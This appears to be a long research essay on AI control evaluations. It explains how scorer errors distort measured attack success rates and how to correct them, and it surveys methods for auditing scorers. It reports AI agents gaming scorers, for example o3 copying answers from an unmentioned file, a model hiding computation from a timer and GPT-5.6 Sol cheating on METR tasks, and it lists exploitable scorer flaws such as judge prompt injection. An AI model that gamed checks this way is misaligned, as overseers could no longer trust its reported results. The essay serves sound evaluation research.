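The same scorer can have a different α under each protocol, because a protocol changes what happens in the runs being scored.

Protocols might differ in whether the agent can reach the files that the scorer reads. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with a tighter version that restricted file access, protected the files used in scoring and checked each step more strictly. Agents gamed 0.8% of runs in the tighter version and 6.5% in the ordinary one, while their success rate barely changed (82.8% and 83.2%). In one run in the ordinary version, o3 copied answers from a precomputed file that the instructions didn't mention. When it couldn't reach the folder containing that file, it did the task honestly.

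These percentages are shares of all runs, so they aren't estimates of α. The tasks also had no harmful side task, and the evaluators deliberately tightened the environment. But a protocol that restricts file access to prevent harm could, as a side effect, reduce gaming in the same way.

A protocol's monitor can also change α, even if the agent never touches the scorer, because wrongly crediting a flagged run doesn't affect the attack success rate. Suppose the side-task scorer credits 5% of failed side tasks under both A and B, and the success rule ignores the main task. Protocol A limits what the agent can do, and its monitor flags nothing, so all 900 unsuccessful attacks per 1,000 can receive false credit, and 45 do. Protocol B relies on its monitor, which flags 688 of the 860 unsuccessful attacks per 1,000. Only the other 172 can receive false credit, and about 9 do. α for the overall verdict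 is therefore 5% under A and 1% under B, as in the table.

The same scorer can therefore make protocols that detect attacks look better than protocols that prevent them. The size of this effect depends on how often the monitor flags failed attempts, so evaluators should not combine the side-task scorer's own α with the overall attack success rate without accounting for these flags.

A stricter protocol may also lead agents to game the scorer more, because it makes the real side task harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three puzzle games and ran five models at five difficulty levels. For most models and games, the share of runs with gaming rose as the puzzle got harder. Thaman also found more gaming on harder tasks. Neither study had side tasks or monitors. If agents in attack runs behave the same way, the protocols that best block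 attacks would have the highest α and would look less safe than they are.

How an attack fails also matters. Experts who reviewed the labeller's false positives at Pinterest usually found borderline content rather than harmless content. Similarly, a side-task scorer may be more likely to count a failed attack as successful if it stopped one step short than if it barely began. Two protocols with the same true rate could then have different values of α because one tends to stop attacks later.

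A protocol can look safer than it is if the scorer misses a larger share of the successful attacks under it. Suppose a new safeguard blocks the most obvious way of causing the harm, but the agent finds another way that the scorer often fails to recognise. If the true attack success rate p stays at 10% and the false positive rate α at 5%, while the false negative rate β rises from 20% to 50%, the recorded rate falls from 12.5% to 9.5%. That is a drop of about a quarter, even though the safeguard has not reduced the number of successful attacks.

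### Measured distortions in other fields

Researchers have measured such distortions in studies that compare prompts or models. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer recorded whether each answer made an unsupported claim about the invented subject, using fixed rules and, for ambiguous cases, a model judge.

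On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of recorded positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the scorer finds. Even an F1 above 0.9 gives little information about α, because F1 leaves out the negatives that the scorer records correctly. It also averages over all the conditions.

Across conditions, α ranged from 2.6% (1 error in 38 cases) to 33.3% (7 in 21). The scorer's signed bias ranged from −4.2 to +14.6 points, so a comparison between the two most extreme conditions would have been wrong by almost 19 points. Each condition had only 48 answers, and a statistical test did not rule out that α was the same in every condition (p = 0.105).

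A second sample is more informative because it includes the same 300 combinations of model and question in each condition. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt that expressed certainty about the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. According to the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8, so there may have been no effect. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8).

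The scorer distorted the other two comparisons less. One difference shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points, and the other hardly changed, from −16.3 to −16.7. None of the three differences changed sign. A single accuracy figure for the whole study could not have shown which of the three results to trust.

Crayton's reference labels came from another model, not from people, so the 7-point error is a disagreement between two automated methods. Labels from a second model for the same answers also gave a difference of 2.3 points. This is therefore less likely to be an accident of one model's judgement, but both models could have made the same mistake. Crayton also did not study control evaluations. The prompt conditions resemble protocols only in that both can change the answers or runs a scorer has to judge.

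*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a case where judge errors reversed which of two models appeared more accurate. Two model judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology when scored against the known answers, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Neither 95% interval included zero.

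The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The factor that shrinks differences between protocols, 1 − α − β, also measures how well a judge makes this distinction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the two judges, it was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. The raw verdicts made Gemma look worse than it was and Qwen look better.

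Biology was an extreme case, and Fiedler also presents a milder one, mathematics. There, the two models' true accuracy was almost identical, and the judges were better and their quality differed less between the models. Gemma still trailed by 4.6 and 3.8 points in the raw verdicts, again with intervals that excluded zero. Two protocols with similar true rates could appear different in the same way. However, both models are small, and marking an exam answer differs from checking whether an agent caused harm, so the sizes of these errors are unlikely to carry over to control evaluations.

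### When both scorers are wrong about the same runs

If the success rule requires both tasks, evaluators also need to know whether the two scorers tend to be wrong about the same runs. Suppose an agent games the main-task scorer in 10% of runs and the side-task scorer in 10%. It games both in 1% of runs if the two are independent, but in 10% if they always happen together. Checking each scorer separately can't distinguish these cases, because each scorer's rate is 10% in both.

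This can determine whether a protocol looks safer or less safe than it is. Suppose that each scorer has an α of 10% and a β of 20%, that attacks really succeed in 10% of runs, and that every other attack fails at both tasks. Suppose also that the monitor flags nothing and that the evaluators don't count a gamed main task as cover.

| | Errors independent | Errors in the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| α for the combined verdict | 1% | 10% |
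| β for the combined verdict | 36% | 20% |
| Break-even point | 2.7% | 33.3% |
| Recorded attack success rate | 7.3% | 17.0% |

When the scorers' errors are independent, the two rarely credit the same failure, but either can reject a real success, so the recorded rate is too low. When their errors overlap fully, the false positives pass both checks and the recorded rate is too high. The true rate and each scorer's quality are the same in both columns.

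The errors probably overlap to some extent, partly because a model that games a task once tends to do so again in the same run. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden solution file available, and repeated this 20 times for each model. The models often played several games before finding and using the file, but once a model had used it, it almost always gamed again. This evidence comes from one game in which the same shortcut was available each time. In a control evaluation, an agent may need different tricks to game the two scorers, although if it finds one scorer's files, it may well find the other's nearby.

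Overlap could also be lower than chance, because an agent with limited time might concentrate on gaming one scorer and either do the other task properly or fail it.

If language models do the scoring, they may also share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked model judges to choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

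Even a moderate correlation between two scorers' errors can greatly increase how often both are wrong in the same run. Among ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from five open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, and among the three leading models it was 0.56. Two scorers that each err in 10% of runs would both err in 1% of runs if their errors were independent, about 2.9% if the correlation were 0.21, and about 6.0% if it were 0.56.

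*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap. Three leading models checked whether agents had met written criteria, and their errors overlapped on average by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, one model tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient. But low overlap doesn't show that the errors were independent. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all errors either makes, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

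In all three studies, the judges answered the same question about each item. The two scorers in a control evaluation answer different questions about the same run, so their errors may overlap less. But the errors may overlap more if one model scores both tasks and accepts an agent's claim to have finished everything. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the combined α by multiplying the separate ones, and have to check both verdicts on the same runs.

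### Is it cautious to overstate attack success?

An evaluator might regard false positives as harmless because they make the protocol look less safe than it is. A company that relies on the inflated attack success rate would then have a margin of safety.

This reasoning works for a single protocol measured against a fixed limit, provided that the recorded rate is higher than the true rate. If a company accepts an attack success rate of up to 15%, a protocol with a true rate of 10% and a recorded rate of 12.5% passes, and would also pass with a perfect scorer. The reasoning fails if the red team discarded a stronger attack, as in the example of policies T and F.

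But evaluators often don't know whether the recorded rate is too high. Protocol B records 12.1% when its true rate is 14%. If the limit were 13%, the company would approve a protocol that exceeds it. An evaluator who assumed that scoring errors always make a protocol look less safe than it is would not think to check for missed attacks.

Overstating the rate can also do harm. With α at 5% and β at 20%, a protocol with a true rate of 4% has a measured rate of 8%. A company with a limit of 5% would reject it, and might add unnecessary restrictions that make the agent less useful. Improving the protocol would not solve the problem, because even a perfect one would have a measured rate of 5%. After enough false alarms, the company might raise the limit or stop taking the evaluation seriously, and would then lose the protection that overstated rates provide.

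The argument fails most clearly when a company is choosing between protocols. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* that a similar habit of using conservative estimates distorts the regulation of health risks. If one set of assumptions gave a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gave 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the higher figure even if it was much less likely to be accurate.

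Scoring errors distort the choice between protocols when they overstate one protocol's risk more than another's. If α were 5% under both A and B, the recorded rates would be 12.5% and 15.5%, which are both too high, but the company would still correctly choose A. When only A has the higher α, the company chooses B, and an error that was meant to be cautious leads to 14 successful attacks in every 100 instead of 10.

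The same thing can happen between two versions of one protocol. Suppose A is the old version and B is the new one, and the evaluators repaired the scorer in between, lowering α from 5% to 1%. The recorded rate falls from 12.5% to 12.1%, so the new version looks slightly safer, although attacks now succeed more often. Rescoring the old version's runs with the repaired scorer would give 8.9%, showing that the rate rose.

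The argument also doesn't extend to usefulness, because false positives in honest runs make the protocol look more useful than it is. A company might then accept a higher attack success rate in return for extra work that it doesn't get.

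## How should a gamed run be counted, and can the estimate be corrected?

In the first example of 1,000 attack runs, the scorer recorded 125 successes, 45 of them unearned. Suppose the agent gamed the scorer in all 45 and the evaluators have found every one. They can count these runs as successes, count them as failures, or drop them and calculate the rate from the other 955.

| Rule for the 45 gamed runs | Calculation | Attack success rate |
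|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 125 ÷ 1,000 | 12.5% |
| Count as failures | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Drop | 80 ÷ 955 | 8.4% |

The true rate is 10%. None of the rules gives that figure, because the scorer also missed 20 real successes. If it had missed none, counting the gamed runs as failures would give 10%, and dropping them would give 10.5%.

Counting them as failures is therefore the right rule for measuring how often harm happened in these runs. But evaluators often want to know what the agent could have done if gaming had been impossible, and each rule rests on a different assumption about that. Counting the 45 runs as successes assumes the agent would have completed the side task in all of them, and counting them as failures assumes it would have completed none. Dropping them assumes it would have succeeded about as often as in the other runs, or in about 4 of the 45.

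Evidence from ordinary benchmarks doesn't favour any one of these assumptions. When Cursor sealed the leaks in SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 could still solve most of the tasks it had been looking up, so counting gamed runs as failures can understate ability. But Thaman found that agents game more on harder tasks. If so, they would do worse than average on those tasks if they didn't game them, and dropping the gamed runs would overstate ability.

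Dropping gamed runs also changes the mix of side tasks. Suppose half of the 1,000 runs are on easy side tasks, with 75 recorded real successes and no gaming, and half are on hard ones, with 5 recorded real successes and all 45 gamed runs. Dropping those 45 leaves fewer hard runs, which raises the rate from 8.0% to 8.4%. If the evaluators calculate a rate for each half and average the two, they get 8.0% again.

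Anthropic dropped all gamed trials from Mythos Preview's final scores on automated research tasks, and people checked every top-scoring trial. In one task, the model had to speed up the training of a language model, and it gamed the measurement by moving the computation into a function that the timer didn't cover. Where the published figure is the best score from several trials, dropping a gamed trial has the same effect as counting it as a failure. For the training task, however, Anthropic reports an average speedup, and dropping trials from an average assumes that without gaming, the model would have done about as well in them as in the remaining ones.

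### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The way gamed runs are counted can't change an attack success rate by more than the share of gamed runs, which is 4.5 points in the example. Other measures can change far more, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a capability test rather than a control evaluation.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It estimated o3's at about 110 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers time skilled people on the tasks, run the agent six times on each, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

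| Rule for detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the usual rule. Under the most generous rule, it could do tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks.

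The estimates differ so much partly because the longest tasks take a person about a day. If an agent passes most of those, the data don't show where its success rate begins to fall, and the curve must extend far beyond the tasks METR tested. A few verdicts on long tasks can then move the crossing point a long way. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The result depended heavily on how much cheating its staff detected and how they treated it. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave a figure far outside the reliable range, and dropping them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low because it counts every detected cheat as a failure, even if the model could have done the task properly.

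METR instead judged the model's abilities from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

A control evaluation can lose data in the same way, even though it doesn't need to extend a curve. If an agent games every run on a side task, dropping those runs leaves no data for estimating how well the protocol prevents the harm that task represents.

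### Runs that cannot be scored

Some runs end without a usable verdict, for example when the test machine crashes before the scorer runs, a company's filter blocks the model's response, or a model judge returns no decision. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Security* that most tools for automated red teaming record such attempts as failed attacks. They confirmed this in PyRIT, a widely used tool.

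Recording unscoreable attacks as failures makes a system look safer than it is, because some of those attacks may have worked. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that the scorer can't score 30 of the successes and 30 of the failures but scores the rest correctly. Recording all 60 unscoreable runs as failures gives an attack success rate of 7.0%. Dropping them gives 7.4%, which is still too low, because they include 30% of the successes but only 3% of the failures. The evaluators should instead report 70 successes, 870 failures and 60 unscoreable runs. These counts show that the true rate is between 7% and 13%.

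Noumi and colleagues expect real successes to be unscoreable more often than failures, because a response that a filter blocks or cuts short often comes from an attack that was working. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. In a control evaluation, a side task that damages the machine could also stop the scorer from running. But failures could instead be unscoreable more often, for instance if agents that get stuck tend to run out of time before the scorer can check anything. Anthropic excluded SHADE-Arena attempts that ended in a technical error, which avoids counting them as failed attacks but still assumes that such errors are unrelated to whether the attack worked.

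### Correcting the rate

Changing the verdict on gamed runs fixes only the errors that someone has found. Evaluators who know the scorer's error rates can correct the overall rate without knowing which verdicts were wrong. The recorded rate q depends on the true rate p as before:

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = α + (1 − α − β)p

and solving for p gives

p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β)

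In the example, q is 12.5%, α is 5% and β is 20%, so p is 7.5% ÷ 0.75, or 10%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for model judges. Subtracting α removes the successes that the scorer would record even if every attack failed. Dividing by 1 − α − β reverses the shrinkage that scoring errors cause. The formula fails if α and β add up to 100%, because the divisor is then zero. If the recorded rate is below α, the result is negative and evaluators normally report zero.

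### Why a corrected rate can be very imprecise

Evaluators have to estimate α and β from runs that people have labelled, and small samples make the correction imprecise. Suppose people label 100 failed attacks and the scorer credited 5 of them. The estimate of α is 5%, but its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. With β held at 20%, the recorded rate of 12.5% corrects to about 13% of attacks getting through if α is 2%, and to about 2% if α is 11%.

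β is uncertain too. When 10% of attacks succeed, a random sample with 100 failures contains only about 11 successes. If the scorer missed 2 of those, the interval for β runs from about 5% to 48%. With α held at 5%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 8% to 16%.

Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² α(1 − α)/m₀ + p² β(1 − β)/m₁ ] ÷ (1 − α − β)²

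Here n is the number of scored runs, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. More scored runs reduce only the first term, so a large evaluation can't make up for too few labels. At a true rate of 10%, the formula multiplies the α term by 0.81 and the β term by 0.01, so most of the labels should go to failed attacks. In an example by Lee and colleagues, α is 30%, β is 10% and the recorded rate is 30%. The corrected rate is zero, but getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labels, even with unlimited scored runs.

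The denominator in the correction increases the variance of the estimate, and the increase is much larger for a poor scorer. The variance grows by a factor of 1.8 when α is 5% and β is 20%, and by a factor of 400 at the error rates of Gao's smallest Qwen judge. Fiedler cites earlier work showing that the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

Crayton tried the correction on the comparison between prompts where the difference was 11.3 points by the automatic scorer and 7.0 by the reference labels. Correcting each prompt's rate separately, with error rates from 48 labelled answers per prompt, gave a difference of 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The corrected figure was too low and hardly closer to 7.0 than the raw one. Crayton concluded that the correction could not replace direct labels on the answers being compared.

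To save labels, evaluators might estimate the error rates under one protocol and use them for another. This can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the rates uncorrected. In the earlier example, protocol A had a true rate of 10% and B had 14%, but B's recorded rate was 0.4 points lower than A's because its α was 1% rather than 5%. If the evaluators apply A's error rates to both, A's corrected rate is 10% and B's is about 9.4%, so the misleading gap grows to 0.6 points. Correcting B with its own error rates gives the true 14%. In Fiedler's simulations, when a judge's quality differed substantially between two models, sharing error rates between them biased the comparison more than using the raw verdicts did.

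### A proven minimum beside an adjusted estimate

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, do not rely on a single corrected figure. Their benchmark measures whether agents stay within the limits set for a security test. It is not a control evaluation, because nobody tells the agent to do harm. Each of the 30 tasks asks for a secret code that the agent can obtain only by breaking the limits, so submitting the code proves that the agent broke them.

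Other agents break the limits without submitting the code, perhaps because the system blocked them or they decided against it. A model judge therefore reads every run without a submitted code. In 1,440 runs across eight models, submitted codes proved 227 violations and the judge found another 331.

To estimate the judge's error rates, an expert labelled 100 of the runs it had read, 50 flagged and 50 unflagged. The expert confirmed 36 of the flagged runs and found no violations in the unflagged ones. Flagged runs were overrepresented in this sample, so Caldwell and colleagues weighted the results to match the full set. They estimated a false-positive rate (α) of 9.5% and a false-negative rate (β) of zero, and used both in a Rogan–Gladen correction of the judge's part of the total.

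| Model | Proven violations | Proven and judged violations | Adjusted estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% (9.2–36.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% (47.0–76.0%) |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% (0.6–13.3%) |

The judge flagged 9.3% of Trinity's remaining runs, slightly less than the estimated α, so the correction removed all the flagged violations and left only the proven ones. Caldwell and colleagues present the first two columns as their main results and use the adjusted estimate to check how much judge error might matter.

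The caution seems justified, because the judge's α was 34.6% on an earlier set of 100 labelled runs. Using that figure, the correction would have removed every violation the judge found for six of the eight models. Most of the judge's errors in that set were on runs where the human labellers also disagreed.

Control evaluators could copy this approach by designing side tasks that leave evidence only real harm could produce. They could also read every recorded success, since attacks that work are usually rare. In the running example, reading the 125 recorded successes would confirm 80 of them and put the true success rate at 8.0% or more. If the evaluators then read a random 100 of the 875 recorded failures and found 2 real successes, they would estimate a total rate of about 9.8%, with an interval from roughly 8.5% to 14%.

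### Combining many automatic verdicts with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use a small set of trusted labels. Evaluators label a random sample of runs, measure how far the scorer's recorded rate is from the true rate in that sample, and use the difference to correct the recorded rate in the remaining runs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how accurate the automatic predictions are.

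Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 attack runs. They find 24 real successes (12.0%), while the scorer recorded 29 (14.5%), so the recorded rate for these runs is 2.5 points too high. In the other 800 runs, the scorer recorded 96 successes (12.0%). Subtracting 2.5 points from that rate gives a corrected estimate of 9.5%.

The general form, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, adds a weight λ for the scorer's verdicts:

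estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (recorded rate in the other runs − recorded rate in the sample)

The estimate is 12.0% with λ at 0, which uses only the trusted labels, and 9.5% with λ at 1, as above. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose λ from the data so that the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the trusted labels alone or from the original method. In this sample the best λ is about 0.5, which gives 10.8%.

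The next table compares the precision of four methods with 200 random labels, using the error rates of the running example.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±3.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than ignoring the scorer, because it uses the labels only to estimate α and β, not to measure how many of the labelled attacks succeeded. But Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the share of successes differs between the labelled runs and the runs being corrected, as long as α and β are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference can become biased when that share differs. Evaluators could therefore label extra successes to estimate β better, but they would have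 to show that the error rates are the same in both sets.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a way to calculate the gain. If people label L of N runs and ρ is the correlation between their labels and the scorer's verdicts, the result is as precise as one from

L ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)]

trusted labels alone. In the running example ρ² is 0.46, so 200 labels are worth about 318. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 too poor to be worth using.

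The method depends on choosing the labelled runs at random. If evaluators label only suspicious runs, the scorer will look worse than it is across the full set, and the correction will be too large. They also need separate labels for improving the scorer and for correcting its results, because the scorer would look too accurate on the runs used to improve it. The correction is needed even when the scorer agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, about 37% of tests on the raw verdicts of a judge with a kappa of 0.81 falsely showed a difference, compared with the intended 5%.

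Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 items per condition, and never fewer than 15. A control evaluation with few successful attacks will need more, because at a true rate of 10%, a sample of 30 contains only about three successes. With the running example's error rates, there is also a 13% chance that the sample contains no scoring errors. The method would then treat the scorer as perfect.

Both corrections estimate how often harm happened in the actual runs. They can't show what the agent would have done without the loophole, and any mistakes in the human labels carry over into the estimates.

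### What to publish

A report on a control evaluation should give enough counts for readers to apply a different rule or repeat the correction. For the running example, with the sample of 200 labelled runs, these would be the main figures:

| Result | Running example |
|---|---|
| Recorded attack success rate | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |
| Gamed runs found | 45 |
| Rate with gamed runs as failures | 8.0% |
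| Rate with gamed runs dropped | 8.4% |
| Unscoreable runs | 0 |
| Labelled sample: real successes | 19 recorded, 5 missed |
| Labelled sample: real failures | 10 credited, 166 recorded correctly |
| Corrected rate (95% interval) | 10.8% (about 7–14%) |

The evaluators should publish these figures for each protocol, along with similar ones for usefulness in honest runs. The labels need to cover the whole success rule, including the main task if the rule requires it. With enough runs, counts for each side task would show whether the gaming is concentrated in a few of them.

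Readers also need to know how the evaluators chose the labelled runs, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed. Arawjo's checklist adds the exact version and prompt of any model judge. Crayton recommends deciding how much scoring error is acceptable before seeing the results, and checking the scorer again whenever the prompts, the models or the scorer change.

The evaluators should also choose their main counting rule in advance, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the result they want. If a company's limit were 10%, the running example would fail if gamed runs counted as successes and pass under the other two rules, while the corrected interval would include the limit. More labels would narrow that interval, but only new runs with the loophole closed would show what the agent can do without the loophole.

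## How can gaming be found and the scorers repaired?

Evaluators can correct a result only for scoring errors they have looked for. They can search a scorer for weaknesses before any agent runs and check its scores afterwards. Nearly all the evidence on how well these methods work comes from ordinary benchmarks, so applying them to the paired scorers of a control evaluation takes some extra steps.

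### Auditing a scorer before any run

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and marks every point where the scorer handles something the agent controls. It then searches for known kinds of flaw. Finally, it builds a demonstration that earns as high a score as possible without doing the tasks, using only what an agent could see and do in a normal run.

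BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The last column of the table shows how many benchmarks had each class as a main flaw behind the demonstration, and some benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Flaw class | What is wrong with the design | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share a machine or a process | 4 |
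| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs material that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Judge prompt injection | Text in the agent's work can influence a model judge | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The scorer looks for certain words instead of a correct result | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Work can meet the scorer's conditions without completing the task | 1 |
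| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on reports that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | 0 |

Most flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. Isolation failures were not especially common, but they tended to expose every task at once, so they are worth looking for first. Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions that a designer can work through by hand. Doing this for the sales report example would reveal a logic gap, because the scorer checks whether the totals file changed but doesn't check the totals the reader sees.

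An audit shows how much gaming is possible, which can be far more than agents usually do. BenchJack could read the scorers, and its demonstration worked on almost all of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for shortcuts without showing them the scorers, and the models found shortcuts on 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later counted 47 of the 89, apparently from the same collection of runs, so such counts are rough. In ordinary runs, where nobody asked for shortcuts, Luo and colleagues found violations on 0% to 13% of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models passed. The rate in a control evaluation could be higher, because the red team keeps whatever scores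 best.

### Tasks that expose gaming

Evaluators can also build tasks that agents can pass only by hacking. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They gave some tasks one wrong expected value and others a pair of tests that required different results for the same input. In the prompt, they told agents to prioritize the instructions over the tests.

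Tasks meant to be impossible also need checking. The researchers ran the altered tests for tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, on both the project's original fix and the unchanged code. Both should fail, but at least one passed in 8.8% of the tasks with a wrong value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, so the researchers removed these tasks. They could not check the other benchmark, a set of contest problems, because it has no standard solutions.

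The result depends heavily on how the researchers make a task impossible. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, 54% of those with contradictory tests and 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong value. These rates measure how an agent behaves when it has no honest way to pass, and it may behave differently on a task it could do. They are also of little use for finding flaws in the original scorer, since the researchers replaced part of it.

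Control evaluators could use the same idea to measure a side-task scorer's α, though nobody appears to have tested this. In the sales report example, they could disconnect the report from the totals file and lock everything else that determines what the reader sees. The agent could still edit the totals file but could not make the report wrong, so every recorded success would be false. If the scorer recorded 10 successes in 200 such runs, the estimated α would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%, without anyone labeling a run. The estimate might not carry over to the normal side task, because an agent that can't do the harm may game more than usual, or notice the change and give up.

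Letting agents report that a task is impossible may reduce gaming. When agents in ImpossibleBench could stop and flag a faulty task, GPT-5's gaming rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. A red team could give its agent the same option for the side task.

In Roth and colleagues' hack-verifiable environments, the task is still solvable but contains a loophole. All of the agent's actions pass through software that records any use of the loophole, so no judge has to interpret the run. The loopholes include a hidden solution file, a bug in a game's code and, in two-player games, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions.

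Agents' use of one loophole was a poor guide to their use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of its sessions. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions and opened the solution file in 10%. A planted loophole therefore can't show how often agents exploit a real scorer's unknown flaws. The alarm can also overcount, because it goes off whenever an agent reads the solution file, even if the agent never uses it.

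Both designs are more useful for testing detectors, because the evaluators know which runs contain gaming. In ImpossibleBench, model judges caught 86–89% of the gamed contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, where the code spans many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 57–65%. The judges sometimes accepted an agent's excuse, such as that it had kept the wrong behaviour for compatibility with older software. Newer judges may do better, but evaluators can find out only by testing them on known cases from their own tasks.

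### Checking recorded successes

After a run, evaluators can score the work again on a separate machine, apply checks the agent never saw, or read the record of what it did. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several detectors on 154 hard contest problems. Agents could read and edit the test files, but the researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also checked for edits to the test files and had model judges read each problem and the submitted program. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

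| Detector | What it flagged | What review found |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 14 programs that passed only the visible tests | 7 gamed, 3 rough heuristics, 4 honest attempts |
| Check for edited test files | 5 deletions and 1 edit | All 6 programs were correct |
| GPT-5 as judge | Gaming among 308 programs, 12 of them gamed | 3 false alarms, 2 missed |

The honest attempts that failed hidden tests were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three heuristics by Claude solved only some inputs but happened to pass every test, including the hidden ones. The file check found real tampering, but none of it turned a wrong program into a pass, because all the deletions came after the tests had passed.

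GPT-5 did best, and four of its five errors were on nine problems whose own tests were faulty or too narrow. But the sample was small and the programs were short. People also didn't review every program that all the detectors cleared, so the count may have missed some gaming. The much lower detection rates on ImpossibleBench's larger tasks are probably a better guide to detection in long agent runs.

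Sediqin and colleagues combined four checks on scores that a benchmark had already recorded:

1. Run the benchmark's own scorer again on the saved work.
2. Trace whether the values in the answer came from a calculation.
3. Compare the agent's claim of success with the new score.
4. Run the agent five times on the same task to see whether the result is stable.

On Agents' Last Exam, the first check found that, for each of five models, between 2 and 9 recorded passes were actually failures and one or two recorded failures were actually passes. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes there (23%) cleared all four checks, compared with 76 of 180 (42%) on Terminal-Bench.

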